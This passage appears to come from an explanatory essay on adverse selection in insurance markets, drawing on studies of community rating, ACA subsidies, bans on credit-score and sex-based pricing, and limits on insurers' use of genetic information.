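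The type of insurance did change. Among small firms that provided cover, the share offering a health maintenance organisation, or HMO, rose by 25 percentage points in New York and hardly at all in the other states. An HMO often leaves members with smaller bills than a traditional plan, but it restricts their choice of doctors and treatments, which makes it less attractive to people who expect to need a lot of care. The shift towards HMOs is close to what Rothschild and Stiglitz's model predicts. Its size is uncertain because the evidence comes from surveys of only 1,405 employers. However, state records show a similar change in individual policies, where the HMO share rose from 8 percent to 25 percent in two years.

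The study is weakest on those individual policies. They covered only about a tenth of privately insured adults in New York, so a serious decline among them could go unnoticed in an average dominated by employers' plans. Buchmueller and DiNardo answer that the ages of people with individual cover also changed in much the same way in all three states. But age is only a rough guide to health.

Anthony Lo Sasso and Ithai Lurie used people's own reports of their health to compare the individual market in states that adopted community rating and guaranteed acceptance between 1990 and 2000 with the market in states that didn't. In an essay for NIHCM, an American health policy foundation, Lo Sasso reports that people in excellent health became 22 percent less likely to have individual cover. Young, unmarried men in excellent health became 54 to 59 percent less likely to have it, while people in poor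 health became 34 to 49 percent more likely. These changes roughly offset each other, so the total share of people with individual cover didn't change significantly.

The number of insured people can stay the same even when there is a great deal of selection. The laws brought sick people into the individual market, but sick people's overall rate of coverage didn't rise significantly, which suggests that many had moved from another kind of insurance. Loss coverage probably rose in the individual market because sicker members replaced healthier ones, but it may not have risen across all insurance. As in New York, the HMO share grew faster in the reforming states, especially among younger people.

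Some markets did much worse. Kentucky and New Hampshire abandoned the rules after serious instability, and Washington State weakened its requirement that insurers accept everyone. Alan Monheit and colleagues wrote in 2004 that New Jersey's individual market, which had adopted community rating in 1993, seemed to be heading for collapse. They attributed this partly to better access to insurance through jobs, which would have drawn people away even without adverse selection. Community-rated markets later recovered most where states expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, in ways that covered many unhealthy adults. Moving the costliest people into a public scheme lowers the common price for everyone else, as a smaller q does in the formula above.

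Curto (2022) studied the private policies that supplement Medicare, the kind Ed Stein could no longer afford when he had cancer. The study compared people living within 25 miles of a border between states with different rules. Connecticut, Maine and New York made insurers accept everyone at a community rate, while six neighbouring states guaranteed only an initial enrolment period and the right to renew. Community rating led to substantial adverse selection. The rule that would have let Stein buy a policy again also lets healthy people wait until they are ill to buy one, and this market has neither a mandate nor an employer to keep them in the pool.

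### Switching plans at Harvard

Selection between plans can be severe even when nearly everyone stays insured. Harvard University had subsidised its employees' more expensive health plans more heavily, but in the mid-1990s it switched to contributing the same amount to each plan.

Suppose a generous health plan costs 6,000 a year and a basic one 4,000. If the employer pays 85 percent of either, an employee pays 900 for the generous plan or 600 for the basic one, a difference of only 300. If the employer instead pays 3,400 towards either plan, the employee pays 2,600 or 600 and faces the full difference of 2,000. This gives healthy employees a good reason to switch to the basic plan. As they leave, the average cost of those who remain in the generous plan rises, and the gap between the two prices grows for reasons unrelated to what the plans offer.

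Cutler and Reber estimated a short-run elasticity of about 2 after Harvard's change. The long-run response was three times as large, because the healthy employees who moved first pushed up the price for the rest. The published version of the study, *Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998), put the resulting welfare loss at 2 to 4 percent of the university's previous health care spending. Harvard's premiums fell by 5 to 8 percent as plans competed harder for members. That saving was a gain for Harvard but came out of insurers' profits, so society as a whole was left with only the loss from selection. The working paper (Cutler and Reber, 1996) had counted a fall in premiums of nearly 10 percent as a gain and judged the reform beneficial overall.

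The elasticity of 2 is at least ten times the estimated elasticities for whether Americans buy health insurance at all. The settings differ, but the contrast helps explain the results from New York. People keep insurance when its price rises but readily change plans, so charging everyone the same price tends to damage generous plans long before it empties the market.

An employer can protect a generous plan by subsidising it, as Harvard once did, but the subsidy may mostly help better-paid employees. One study that Siegelman cites found such a subsidy was worth $710 to employees earning over $120,000 and $330 to those earning under $35,000.

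### Requiring people to insure

Massachusetts kept community rating and in 2006 passed a law that required residents to have health insurance. In a 2015 article, Martin Hackmann, Jonathan Kolstad and Amanda Kowalski found that premiums and insurers' average costs in the state's individual market both fell significantly under the law. They estimated the annual gain from reduced adverse selection at 4.1 percent per person, or $51.1 million for the state.

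The fall in average costs is the most telling result, because it suggests that the newcomers were healthier than the existing members. The fall in premiums is harder to interpret because insurers' profit margins also shrank. Massachusetts also merged its individual and small-firm markets in July 2007 and introduced subsidies, and either change could have affected prices.

The mandate didn't stop all selection. According to the NIHCM essay, a 2010 consultants' report for the state found that some people bought cover only when they needed expensive treatment and dropped it afterwards. Limits on when people can enrol would make this harder.

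A mandate to buy insurance can also reduce the share of people in generous plans. Suppose people can choose a generous plan, a basic plan or no insurance. Most of the uninsured are cheap to cover, and when the law makes them buy insurance, they tend to choose the basic plan. Its average cost falls, and the lower price attracts some of the healthier members of the generous plan. Siegelman cites estimates from a 2023 study by Michael Geruso and three colleagues, in which a mandate that raised enrolment by 25 percentage points could cut the generous plans' market share by more than 15 points. Legislators could reasonably disagree about such a law, depending on whether they want everyone insured or good cover for the chronically ill.

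### Subsidies under the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act brought community rating to the whole American individual market, with some variation by age, and combined it with a mandate and subsidies. Congress then cut the penalty for going uninsured to zero from 2019. Enrolment on the Act's marketplaces, where people buy subsidised cover, fell that year but didn't fall again until 2026.

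Subsidies are the most likely reason no spiral followed. The tax credit for a typical customer is the price of a benchmark plan minus a fixed share of the customer's income. If that share is 3,000 and the benchmark costs 8,000, the credit is 5,000. If healthy people then leave and the benchmark rises to 9,000, the credit rises to 6,000 and the customer still pays 3,000. The government absorbs the increase that would otherwise have driven out the next-healthiest group. The subsidies make it hard to tell how much the mandate had helped stabilize the market, but the market clearly didn't need the penalty to survive.

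A more generous version of the credit, which expired at the end of 2025, also covered people earning more than four times the poverty level. It capped what they paid for a benchmark plan at 8.5 percent of their income. Someone above that level with an income of $70,000 and a benchmark premium of $12,000 would have paid $5,950 in 2025. In 2026, the same plan would cost them the full $12,000, plus any increase in the premium.

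The marketplaces then shrank. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) that the number of people with paid-up cover in February fell from 21.8 million to 19.2 million, or 12 percent. Sign-ups had fallen by only 5 percent, but many people never paid or soon stopped paying. In a KFF poll, 9 percent of those enrolled in 2025 said they had become uninsured. Wakely, an actuarial consultancy, reports in *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?* that the Congressional Budget Office had projected that the wider individual market would fall from an average of 25.4 million people to about 20 million.

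| Average monthly premium | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax credits | $619 | $741 |
| After tax credits | $113 | $178 |

These averages, from Fierce Healthcare's *CMS*, a news report on federal data, reflect what customers were charged after many had changed plans. Their payments rose by 58 percent. If they had kept the same plan, their payments would have risen by an average of 114 percent, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million*. Much of the difference probably comes from people choosing cheaper plans or leaving. The share of customers with reduced deductibles and other charges also fell, from 51 percent to 37 percent. That help is generally available only to people on modest incomes who choose a mid-level "silver" plan, so the drop is consistent with a move to plans that cover less, though changes in customers' incomes could also have contributed.

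Enrolment changes varied widely between states. New Mexico replaced the lost federal money in full, and its enrolment grew by 14 percent. Ohio and Oklahoma each lost about 32 percent. KFF found that all nine states with their own subsidies did better than the national average, although these states also ran their own marketplaces, which may have helped in other ways. California still lost 9 percent, nearly 175,000 people, despite having its own subsidy, according to Covered California's *Many Californians Go Uninsured after Expiration of Federal Enhanced Tax Credits*. Texas lost only 4 percent without a state subsidy, perhaps because a state pricing rule lets many subsidised customers get a plan for little or nothing.

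Not all of this can be attributed to adverse selection. Losing a subsidy raises the price for sick and healthy people alike, and enrolment figures don't show which of them left. The 20 percent rise in premiums before tax credits is not conclusive either, since Wakely also attributes it to rising medical costs and a correction of earlier underpricing. The marketplaces still have more members than they had before the enhanced credits began.

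## What happened when sex and credit scores were taken out of prices

Community rating removes nearly every predictor of illness from health premiums. Laws on car, home and life insurance more often ban a single factor, so insurers can still sort customers by the others. Economists have studied such bans on credit scores in Washington State and on sex-based prices in Europe.

### Washington's ban on credit scores

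Most American home insurers charge more to customers with poor credit records. Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Protection*, measured the difference using 70 million policies linked to the owners' mortgages and to a model of each property's disaster risk. They sorted owners into five groups by credit score and found that in 2024 the lowest group paid about $550 a year more than the highest for similar cover, or roughly 24 percent of the average premium. Over the decade from 2015, a poor credit score raised premiums about as much as living in a disaster-prone house did.

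In March 2021 Washington's insurance commissioner issued an emergency rule against credit-based pricing, arguing that the pandemic and federal relief for mortgage borrowers had made credit records unreliable. The rule took effect in June. Insurers could comply by giving every customer the same "neutral" credit factor, set so that total premiums stayed the same. If half of an insurer's customers had been paying $1,800 and half $1,200 because of their credit, everyone would now pay $1,500.

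A court overturned the rule in October 2021. The commissioner adopted it again in 2022, but litigation kept it on hold until a court's final ruling that August. So the ban was in force for only about four months, although some insurers kept their neutral factors until the final ruling.

Home policies usually renew once a year, so an owner whose policy renewed in May 2021 kept a credit-based price for another year, while a similar owner who renewed in July did not. Blonz and colleagues compared how premiums changed at renewal in each credit group. They followed the same mortgages over time, so lasting differences between owners or houses could not distort the results.

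Before the ban, premiums in all five credit groups had moved in parallel. Relative to the middle group, premiums in the lowest group fell by about $175 a year during the ban and those in the highest rose by about $100, so the gap between the two narrowed by about $275. Because these figures are relative, individual bills may have changed by somewhat more or less. By October 2021 the ban had removed around 70 percent of the link between credit scores and premiums, but the link was back to its old strength by September 2022.

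Blonz and colleagues found that homeowners barely changed their coverage limits or deductibles after the ban, and found no sign that it affected mortgage arrears. But the data included only people with mortgages, and lenders usually require them to have home insurance. An owner with good credit who disliked the higher price could switch insurers but could hardly go without cover. The price changes were also small, and many people renew insurance without looking at it closely. So although the study is good evidence about who paid, it is weak evidence about what would happen if customers were free to drop their insurance.

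### Whether insurers could rebuild the credit score

In Washington, about 30 percent of the link between credit scores and premiums remained after the ban. Some of this may have come from correlated factors that insurers could still use, such as claims history, and some from insurers that had not yet fully complied. Four months is too short to show how well insurers could replace credit scores if they had time to redesign their models.

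California, Maryland and Massachusetts banned credit-based pricing of home insurance in the early 2000s, so they provide evidence over a longer period. From 2015 to 2024, the price gap between the lowest and highest credit groups averaged about $170 in these states and $382 in the others. The ban may not explain the whole difference, because the three states differ from the rest in other ways. But Washington shows that a ban can narrow the gap, and the three states suggest that it can stay narrow for two decades, so insurers evidently find the credit score hard to replace.

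Blonz and colleagues also asked why the score predicts claims. They divided the expected cost of a policy into three parts:

expected claims = P(damage) × average damage × P(owner files a claim, given damage).

The first two parts don't seem to explain much. Owners with poor credit paid just as much extra after the researchers allowed for disaster risk, and most of the surcharge remained even for houses less than 15 years old, where neglected maintenance should matter less. The third looks more promising. Areas with lower average scores had more frequent but smaller claims, as one would expect if people with little savings claim for damage that richer neighbours pay for themselves.

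Suppose two owners each have a 10 percent chance each year of a leak that costs 2,000 to repair, and both have a 1,500 deductible. One owner claims the remaining 500 because she can't pay for the repair otherwise. The other pays the whole bill to avoid having a claim on his record. The first costs the insurer 50 a year on average and the second nothing, although their houses are equally risky.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the policy data didn't include individual claims. If the explanation is right, it supports what consumer representatives told regulators about car insurance, that credit scores predict who files a claim rather than who has an accident. A defender of actuarial fairness can answer that the first owner still costs the insurer more, but that owner is only using the policy as it was sold, and she pays more for doing so because she has less money.

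### What insurers expected from the European ban

In December 2011, a year before the European Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* ruling took effect, the consultancy Oxera published forecasts from a study for the German insurers' association. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011) estimated the following changes for selected products and customers, with wide differences between countries:

| Customer | Forecast change |
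|---|---|
| Man aged 65 buying an annuity | Income lower by about 5% or more |
| Woman aged 40 buying life insurance | Premium higher by about 30% or more |
| Woman aged 20 buying car insurance | Premium higher by 11% or more |

These figures describe a transfer between the sexes that leaves the average price unchanged, but Oxera expected the average to rise as well. An insurer that must quote one price has to guess how many men and women will buy, and it may hold extra capital in case it guesses wrong. Women were also a minority of life insurance customers. If men cost 300 a year to insure and women 200, and 70 percent of customers are men, the single price is 270. Women then pay 35 percent more than their expected cost. If enough of them leave to raise the men's share to 85 percent, the price rises to 285.

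Oxera looked at the Netherlands and Belgium, which had required equal car insurance prices for men and women since 2008. Dutch 20-year-olds of either sex paid about 80 percent more than 40-year-olds. In Germany and France, which still allowed sex-based prices, young men paid 60 to 70 percent more than 40-year-olds, and young women paid 35 to 40 percent more. Oxera took this as a sign that a single price for both sexes ends up close to the men's price.

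That inference is weak. A price that averages men and women should fall between the two, but the Dutch surcharge was higher than even young men faced in Germany or France. Extra costs from the ban could have raised it, but so could any other difference in how Dutch insurers treat inexperienced drivers. Comparing Dutch prices from before and after 2008 would have been a much better test.

Oxera's article also didn't discuss substitute variables, such as car size or occupation, which could make the transfer smaller than forecast. Huang and Salm, two economists who studied the ban in Germany, cite a 2016 study by Aseervatham and colleagues showing that a ban may hardly affect prices if sex is strongly correlated with the predictors insurers are still allowed to use.

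### Women and private health insurance in Germany

Germany has two health insurance systems. Most people belong to the public one, where contributions depend on income and insurers must accept everyone. About a tenth have private insurance, where premiums depend on health and, until the ban, sex. Only certain groups may choose the private system, mainly high earners, civil servants, the self-employed and people in "mini-jobs", which at the time paid 450 euros a month or less. The ban made private insurance cheaper for women relative to men but did not change contributions in the public system.

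Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, used a large annual survey of German residents from 2004 to 2015 to see who switched between public and private health insurance. Because the ban affected both sexes, they had no unaffected group for comparison, so they measured how the difference between women's and men's switching rates changed.

Before the ban, women were 0.6 percentage points less likely than similar men to move from public to private insurance in a given year. Afterwards the difference shrank by 0.4 points, or two-thirds. Only about 1.2 percent of publicly insured men and 0.6 percent of women switched in an average year.

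| Group | Women's switching rate relative to men's before the ban | Change after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −0.4 points | +0.3 points |
| Self-employed | −2.9 points | +3.7 points |
| People in mini-jobs | −1.6 points | +2.0 points |

The response was strongest among the self-employed and people in mini-jobs, for whom the earlier difference disappeared. Huang and Salm found no significant change among civil servants, though their sample was small. Civil servants receive a subsidy for private insurance but not for public insurance, so most have good reason to go private whatever the price difference between the sexes. This pattern makes it more likely that prices drove the change. However, women's switching had also risen relative to men's in 2010, before the court ruled, by about as much as it did after the ban. This weakens that explanation somewhat, although the 2010 estimate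 was less precise and could be chance.

The ban had no significant effect on moves from private to public insurance. The law makes such moves difficult, and generally impossible after age 55. People who already had private policies could also keep their old contracts, so men who had joined at the lower male price didn't have to pay more.

Women have higher average health costs than men, and private insurers had tended to attract healthier people. Huang and Salm concluded in the published version of their study, *The effect of a ban on gender‐based pricing on risk selection* (2020), that the ban worsened the private system's mix of risks and improved the public system's. Their survey didn't record individual costs, so they inferred this from average costs. When they used doctor visits as a rough measure of cost, they found no significant change.

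The conclusion about the public system also depends on who switched. Private insurers could still reject applicants or charge them more because of their health, so the women who switched were probably healthier than average. Suppose the average member of the public system costs 3,000 a year, a healthy woman 2,500 and a healthy man 1,800. A healthy man who stays because of the ban keeps the public system's average cost down, while a healthy woman who leaves because of it pushes the average up. Either event narrows the difference between women's and men's switching rates, so we can't tell from that difference alone whether the public system gained.

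When Huang and Salm excluded civil servants, they also found that women's private premiums fell relative to men's, as the ban's supporters wanted. But the survey had little information on what each policy covered, so the size of the change is uncertain. The result also can't confirm or refute Oxera's forecasts for other kinds of insurance.

### Annuities that pay less with age

Insurers can also respond to a ban by changing what they sell. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, studied this in the British market for retirement annuities, which workers with tax-favoured pension savings had to buy at the time. Annuity customers who live longer cost insurers more, and women live longer on average, so a ban on sex-based prices moves money from men to women.

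The study is a simulation and predates the European ban. Its model has two types of retiree, long-lived and short-lived. Both sexes include both types, but more women than men are long-lived. Insurers know a customer's sex but not their type. When the law stops them from pricing by sex, they can offer two annuities, one that pays a level income and one that pays more at first and less in old age. Customers then sort themselves, because someone who expects to live to 95 will be wary of the second.

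A simplified example, in which all women are long-lived and all men short-lived, shows how this affects the transfer. Suppose equal numbers of men and women retire with savings of 100 each. All of them live through the first decade of retirement, but only 40 percent of men and 80 percent of women live through the second. Ignoring interest and costs, the possible annuities are:

| | First decade | Second decade | Average value to a man | Average value to a woman |
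|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-based prices: men | 71.4 | 71.4 | 100 | |
| Sex-based prices: women | 55.6 | 55.6 | | 100 |
| One annuity for everyone | 62.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 112.5 |
| Choice of two: falling | 78 | 39 | 93.6 | |
| Choice of two: level | 59 | 59 | | 106.2 |

With a single annuity, each man gives up 12.5 to the women. When insurers offer a choice between a level annuity and a falling one, men do better with the falling one. If people value money according to the logarithm used earlier, women prefer the level one, even though they could take the falling annuity and save part of the early income. Without insurers asking anyone's sex, the transfer then falls by about half, to about 6.4.

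Private saving matters a great deal in the full model. If insurers could see and control what customers saved, they could offer short-lived customers an annuity that stayed nearly level until they reached their late nineties and then fell sharply. That would deter long-lived customers from choosing it while barely harming anyone else, and banning sex-based prices would then transfer nothing. But people can save without telling their insurer, so the long-lived can protect themselves against a steep fall. The annuity for the short-lived then has to decline earlier and more gradually, which separates the two types less effectively.

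Finkelstein and colleagues calculated a range of possible outcomes under competition rather than predicting a single one. They found that insurers could undo up to half of the transfer that a single compulsory annuity would produce by redesigning their contracts. In most cases, men still lost the equivalent of at least 3 percent of their retirement wealth. The estimated loss of efficiency was small, but the study assumed that everyone had to buy an annuity, which excluded the most obvious source of loss.

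The model also leaves out administrative costs and any wish to leave money to heirs, and its best annuities don't look like those British insurers sold. It therefore shows how far redesign could go, but the real effect may have been smaller. Regulators can also limit redesign, for example by forbidding annuities whose payments fall over time.

### When customers can leave

A substantial part of the transfer remained in both Washington and the simulated annuity market, even though insurers still had other tools. But in both cases, the people who paid more had little chance to leave. People in Germany had more choice, and the ban there did change who bought private insurance. However, Germans who turned down private cover still had public insurance, so their decisions don't show how many people would go uninsured.

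Life insurance is a harder case because people can decline to buy it. Under the earlier rule for when low-risk customers stay, the women charged 270 in the example would keep their cover only if certainty was worth at least 35 percent of their expected loss to them. Men facing a 5 percent cut in annuity income have less reason to leave, though Oxera warned that they might put their savings elsewhere if the law allowed it. Evidence from compulsory markets can't show whether a ban on pricing by sex would reduce how much life cover women hold.

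### California and marital status

California's latest proposal concerns car insurance, which drivers must have. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed, insurers must base prices mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of experience. They may use other factors only with the regulator's approval. The state removed sex from the permitted factors in 2019, but has allowed marital status since 1996 if it is substantially related to the risk of loss.

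Unmarried drivers challenged that permission in court. They alleged that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married drivers for the same cover, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The group also cites a 2025 test in which the insurer GEICO quoted $331.40 for six months to a single 50-year-old with a clean record, and $250.40 to an otherwise identical married driver. In July 2026 a divided California Court of Appeal upheld the 1996 regulation in *Ison v. Lara* (2026), according to *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California* (Rosanes, 2026).

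Two months later the insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, who had defended the regulation in that case, proposed to end it. Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026) quotes him as saying that prices should depend on "how you drive, not whether you're married." The California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) include the proposal, dated 16 September, but as of 13 November they included no announcement that the department had adopted it.

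If an insurer had equal numbers of customers at the two GEICO prices and had to charge them the same, each would pay about $291 every six months. The single driver would pay about $40 less and the married driver about $40 more. The actual change could be smaller if other permitted factors, such as years of driving experience, also distinguish married from single drivers. But California controls substitutes more tightly than Washington, whose rule just removed one factor, because a California insurer would need the commissioner's approval before replacing marital status with a new variable.

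## What bans on genetic information protect and what they cost

People can choose not to find out whether they carry a gene for a disease, whereas they already know their sex. Some may avoid testing because they fear what an insurer would do with the result. Bans on genetic information therefore aim to stop insurers from refusing healthy people or charging them more because of their genes, and to let people take useful tests without worrying about insurance. The likely drawback is adverse selection, because customers who have taken a test can act on the result while the insurer can't.

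### What the rules cover

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, but it doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Other countries and some American states have gone further. The California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *Genetic testing for life and disability insurance* (2026), an analysis for legislators, compares several of their rules.

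| Rule | Status | Insurance covered | When insurers may still use a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, GINA (2008) | In force | Health | Life, disability and long-term care cover fall outside it |
| Canada, Genetic Non-Discrimination Act (2017) | In force | All kinds | Insurers may not require a test or its result |
| UK, Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance | Voluntary agreement | Life, critical illness, income protection | Approved tests only, with financial limits |
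| Australia, 2026 act | In force since 8 October 2026 | Life | Results that customers volunteer and that don't count against them |
| California, AB 1798 | Signed 30 September 2026 | Life and disability | Results in medical records that rule out a suspected problem |

Canada's act has the harshest penalties, with fines of up to C$1 million or five years in prison. Britain relies instead on an agreement in which the Association of British Insurers keeps to a code and the government refrains from passing a stricter law. Independent experts must approve a test before insurers may ask for its result, and so far they have approved only the test for Huntington's disease. Insurers also may not ask for results on policies up to the financial limits, which are £500,000 for life cover, £300,000 for critical illness cover and £30,000 a year for income protection.

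Australia used to have a similar arrangement. From July 2019, under an industry moratorium, customers didn't have to disclose unfavourable results for life cover of up to A$500,000, with lower limits for other policies. A statute, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), has now replaced the moratorium and applies to policies of any size. An insurer commits an offence if it asks for or uses protected genetic information in assessing a customer, even if the information made no difference to the decision. The protection also covers whether the customer or a blood relative has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to.

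California already restricted insurers' power to demand genetic tests, but insurers could still find results in an applicant's medical records and use them. AB 1798, which Ricardo Lara sponsored as insurance commissioner, mostly ends that practice. GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026) reproduces the final text, which should take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill bars life and disability insurers from asking about genetic tests, basing prices on them, or ever using results from consumer testing kits.

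The committee had wanted to let insurers use genetic results from medical records for policies above $1.5 million, but the final law has no such exception. The size of policies affects how much a ban costs customers. Suppose that 100,000 people have life insurance, and ten of them know they carry a gene that adds 50 percentage points to their chance of dying while covered. If each of the ten has a $200,000 policy, which is close to the American average, their extra expected claims come to $1 million, or $10 per customer. If each buys $5 million of cover, the cost is $250 per customer. If the ban applied only to the first $1.5 million of each person's cover, that cost would fall to $75.

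### Family history and good news

The Australian and Californian laws both let insurers use a customer's diagnosed illnesses and those of relatives. An insurer can therefore still ask whether an applicant's mother had Huntington's disease. If she did, the applicant has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, so an insurer can learn a great deal from family history about someone who has never taken a genetic test.

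Both laws also allow insurers to use some favorable test results, which can weaken the protection for everyone else with the same family history. Suppose 100 adults each have a parent with Huntington's disease, and 50 of them carry the gene. If 40 take the test, about 20 will learn that they don't carry it and can show the insurer their results to get the standard price. The remaining 80 include all 50 carriers, so the average chance of carrying the gene in that group rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. An insurer that prices by family history could then raise its price for the whole group, including the 60 people who haven't taken the test. If all 100 took it, only the carriers would still pay the higher price, which would reflect the full cost of insuring someone with the gene.

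An exception for favourable results also helps people who don't carry the gene, but makes it more expensive for others not to find out. Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026), in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, point out that lower premiums for people with good results could pressure others to get tested and so undermine their "right not to know".

### How often insurers discriminate

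In 2013 Yann Joly and colleagues reviewed more than twenty years of research on genetic discrimination in life insurance. They found clear evidence of individual cases, but most studies couldn't show how common such cases were or how much harm they did. The research focused on a few well-known conditions, and the studies were too small and too different to combine statistically. Some studies found so few cases that the cases could have been mistakes rather than deliberate policy.

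For an Australian survey published in 2008, Sandra Taylor and colleagues wrote to 2,667 adults who had approached genetics clinics about predictive tests between 1998 and 2003. Fewer than half replied. Of the 1,185 who did, 951 had no symptoms, and 93 of these, or about 10 percent, reported that someone had treated them badly because of their genetic information. Life insurance accounted for 42 percent of the reported incidents, more than any other area.

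People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would make 10 percent too high. The 93 were only 3.5 percent of everyone the researchers contacted. The survey also relied on people's own accounts, and an applicant can't always tell whether an insurer refused them because of a test, a family history or something else. But the survey missed anyone who avoided genetics clinics for fear of discrimination.

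In *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions*, the American life insurers' trade body, ACLI, says it knows of no complaints from consumers or the state's insurance department, and takes this as evidence that California's old rules worked. This is weak evidence, since many people don't know how to complain. In the Australian survey, only 15 percent of respondents knew where to take an official complaint about genetic discrimination.

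### Whether people avoid tests

A ban could be worthwhile even if insurers rarely discriminate, because fear of discrimination may keep people from taking tests. The ALS Association, a patient group that supported AB 1798, told legislators that 28 percent of people in a randomised study declined genomic research because they feared insurance discrimination, and that over 60 percent of adults worry about how genetic results could affect their access to life, disability or long-term care insurance. It is unclear whether the 28 percent is a share of everyone invited or only of those who refused. Surveys of worry also don't reliably predict behaviour, since many worried people still take the test.

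These figures show that people are afraid, but not how much a ban would reduce their fear. A ban can reassure people only if they hear about it and believe it. Rensink and colleagues report that many Dutch people at risk of genetic disease think a bad result could stop them from getting a mortgage, even where this isn't true. Dutch law lets insurers ask about genetic results only for policies above a financial threshold. A simple rule that covers every policy may reassure people more than one with thresholds and lists of approved tests, which is a point in favour of Australia's statute over the moratorium it replaced. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare how many people took genetic tests before and after such a change.

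The harm from avoiding a genetic test also depends on what someone can do with the result. No treatment yet slows Huntington's disease, so people can reasonably decide not to be tested. Someone with an inherited risk of bowel cancer can have regular examinations that catch it early. If they avoid the test because they worry about insurance, they may die of a preventable disease, and their life insurer may have to pay the claim sooner.

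### Single genes and long-term care insurance

The best evidence that people act on genetic information comes from long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that people with the Huntington's gene were up to five times as likely as the general population to own this insurance. They found a similar pattern when comparing people who had tested positive with people from affected families who had tested negative.

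The REVEAL trial studied a much more common variant, APOE ε4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease two- or threefold. Perhaps a quarter of people of European descent carry it. Researchers gave volunteers their APOE results and asked about their insurance a year later. Of those who learned that they carried the variant, 16.7 percent had changed their long-term care cover, compared with 1.9 percent of those who learned that they didn't. These percentages, which Cathleen Zick and colleagues published in 2005, are imprecise because they came from only 148 people. The volunteers were also relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease and may have thought about care more than most people do.

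Banning insurers from using genetic test results can raise their costs more when many carriers become somewhat more likely to buy insurance than when a few become much more likely. Suppose that 10 percent of people normally buy long-term care insurance, which costs the insurer an average of 35,000 per customer over a lifetime. Suppose also that one person in 10,000 has the Huntington's mutation and would cost 200,000. If carriers become five times as likely to buy, the average cost per customer rises by about 66, or 0.2 percent. For the APOE variant, suppose that the quarter of people who carry it cost 50,000 each and everyone else costs 30,000. If these carriers become twice as likely to buy, the average cost rises from 35,000 to 38,000, or by nearly 9 percent. Huntington's disease inspired many of the existing rules on genetic tests, but the mutation is rare enough that an insurer can absorb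 the cost of ignoring it.

### Scores that combine many genes

Most common diseases depend on very many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers can add up the weighted effects to produce a polygenic index, a single number that partly predicts a person's risk. Everyone has an index for each of these diseases, so even a customer without a rare mutation can learn something useful that the insurer is not allowed to use.

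In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (2024, revised May 2026), Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér estimated how much adverse selection this could cause in critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease. They analysed data from 446,570 participants of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic data and medical records from about 500,000 people. They modelled policies bought at age 35 that pay out if a covered disease appears by 65. Seven policies covered one disease each, and two more, one for men and one for women, covered nearly all of the seven.

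In the study's model, the insurer knows each customer's family history, smoking, weight, blood pressure and other ordinary risk factors. It uses these to group people whose risk is between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average into a standard class, and charges them all the same price. Customers know everything the insurer knows and may also know their polygenic indexes. The study measures how widely risks then vary within the standard class.

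Nobody knows exactly how accurate future indexes will be, so the researchers used estimates of heritability, the share of the variation in disease risk that comes from genetic differences. The lower estimate counts only the common variants that scientists usually measure, while the upper one comes from comparing identical and non-identical twins. For prostate cancer, today's index explains 9.9 percent of the variation in risk, and a future one would explain 18 percent by the lower estimate and 57 percent by the upper.

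To measure selection, they used the implicit tax, which comes from Hendren's research on the people whom insurers refuse. Suppose a customer has a risk r, and let A be the average risk of everyone in the class whose risk is at least r. The implicit tax is

t(r) = [A / (1 − A)] / [r / (1 − r)] − 1.

The tax is the percentage above their own fair price that a customer would have to pay if only people at equal or higher risk bought the policy. If the customer's risk is 5 percent and the average risk in that group is 8 percent, the fair prices are about 5.3 and 8.7 cents per dollar of cover, so the tax is 65 percent. The study's main figure for each policy is the lowest tax that anyone outside the riskiest fifth of the class would face. Hendren had found taxes of 7 to 35 percent in insurance markets that worked, and 43 to 83 percent for groups that insurers refused to cover.

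| Policy | No genetic information | Today's indexes | Future indexes, lower estimate | Future indexes, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65% | 134% |
| Colorectal cancer | 6% | 27% | 62% | 410% |
| Breast cancer | 7% | 37% | 58% | 110% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6% | 37% | 71% | over 1,000% |
| Schizophrenia | 6% | 42% | 178% | over 1,000% |
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
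| Alzheimer's disease | 7% | 118% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| Several diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Several diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

With today's indexes, the policies that cover several diseases are still within the range of working markets. They are the closest to what insurers sell, and they usually show less selection than single-disease policies because someone with a high genetic risk of one illness may have a low risk of another. With future indexes, every policy falls within or above the range where insurers had refused cover.

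The largest numbers are for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, and they can mislead. These diseases rarely appear between the ages of 35 and 65, so most people's own fair price is close to zero, and even a small absolute increase looks like a very large tax. The results for policies that cover several diseases are more informative.

### How many people would have to know

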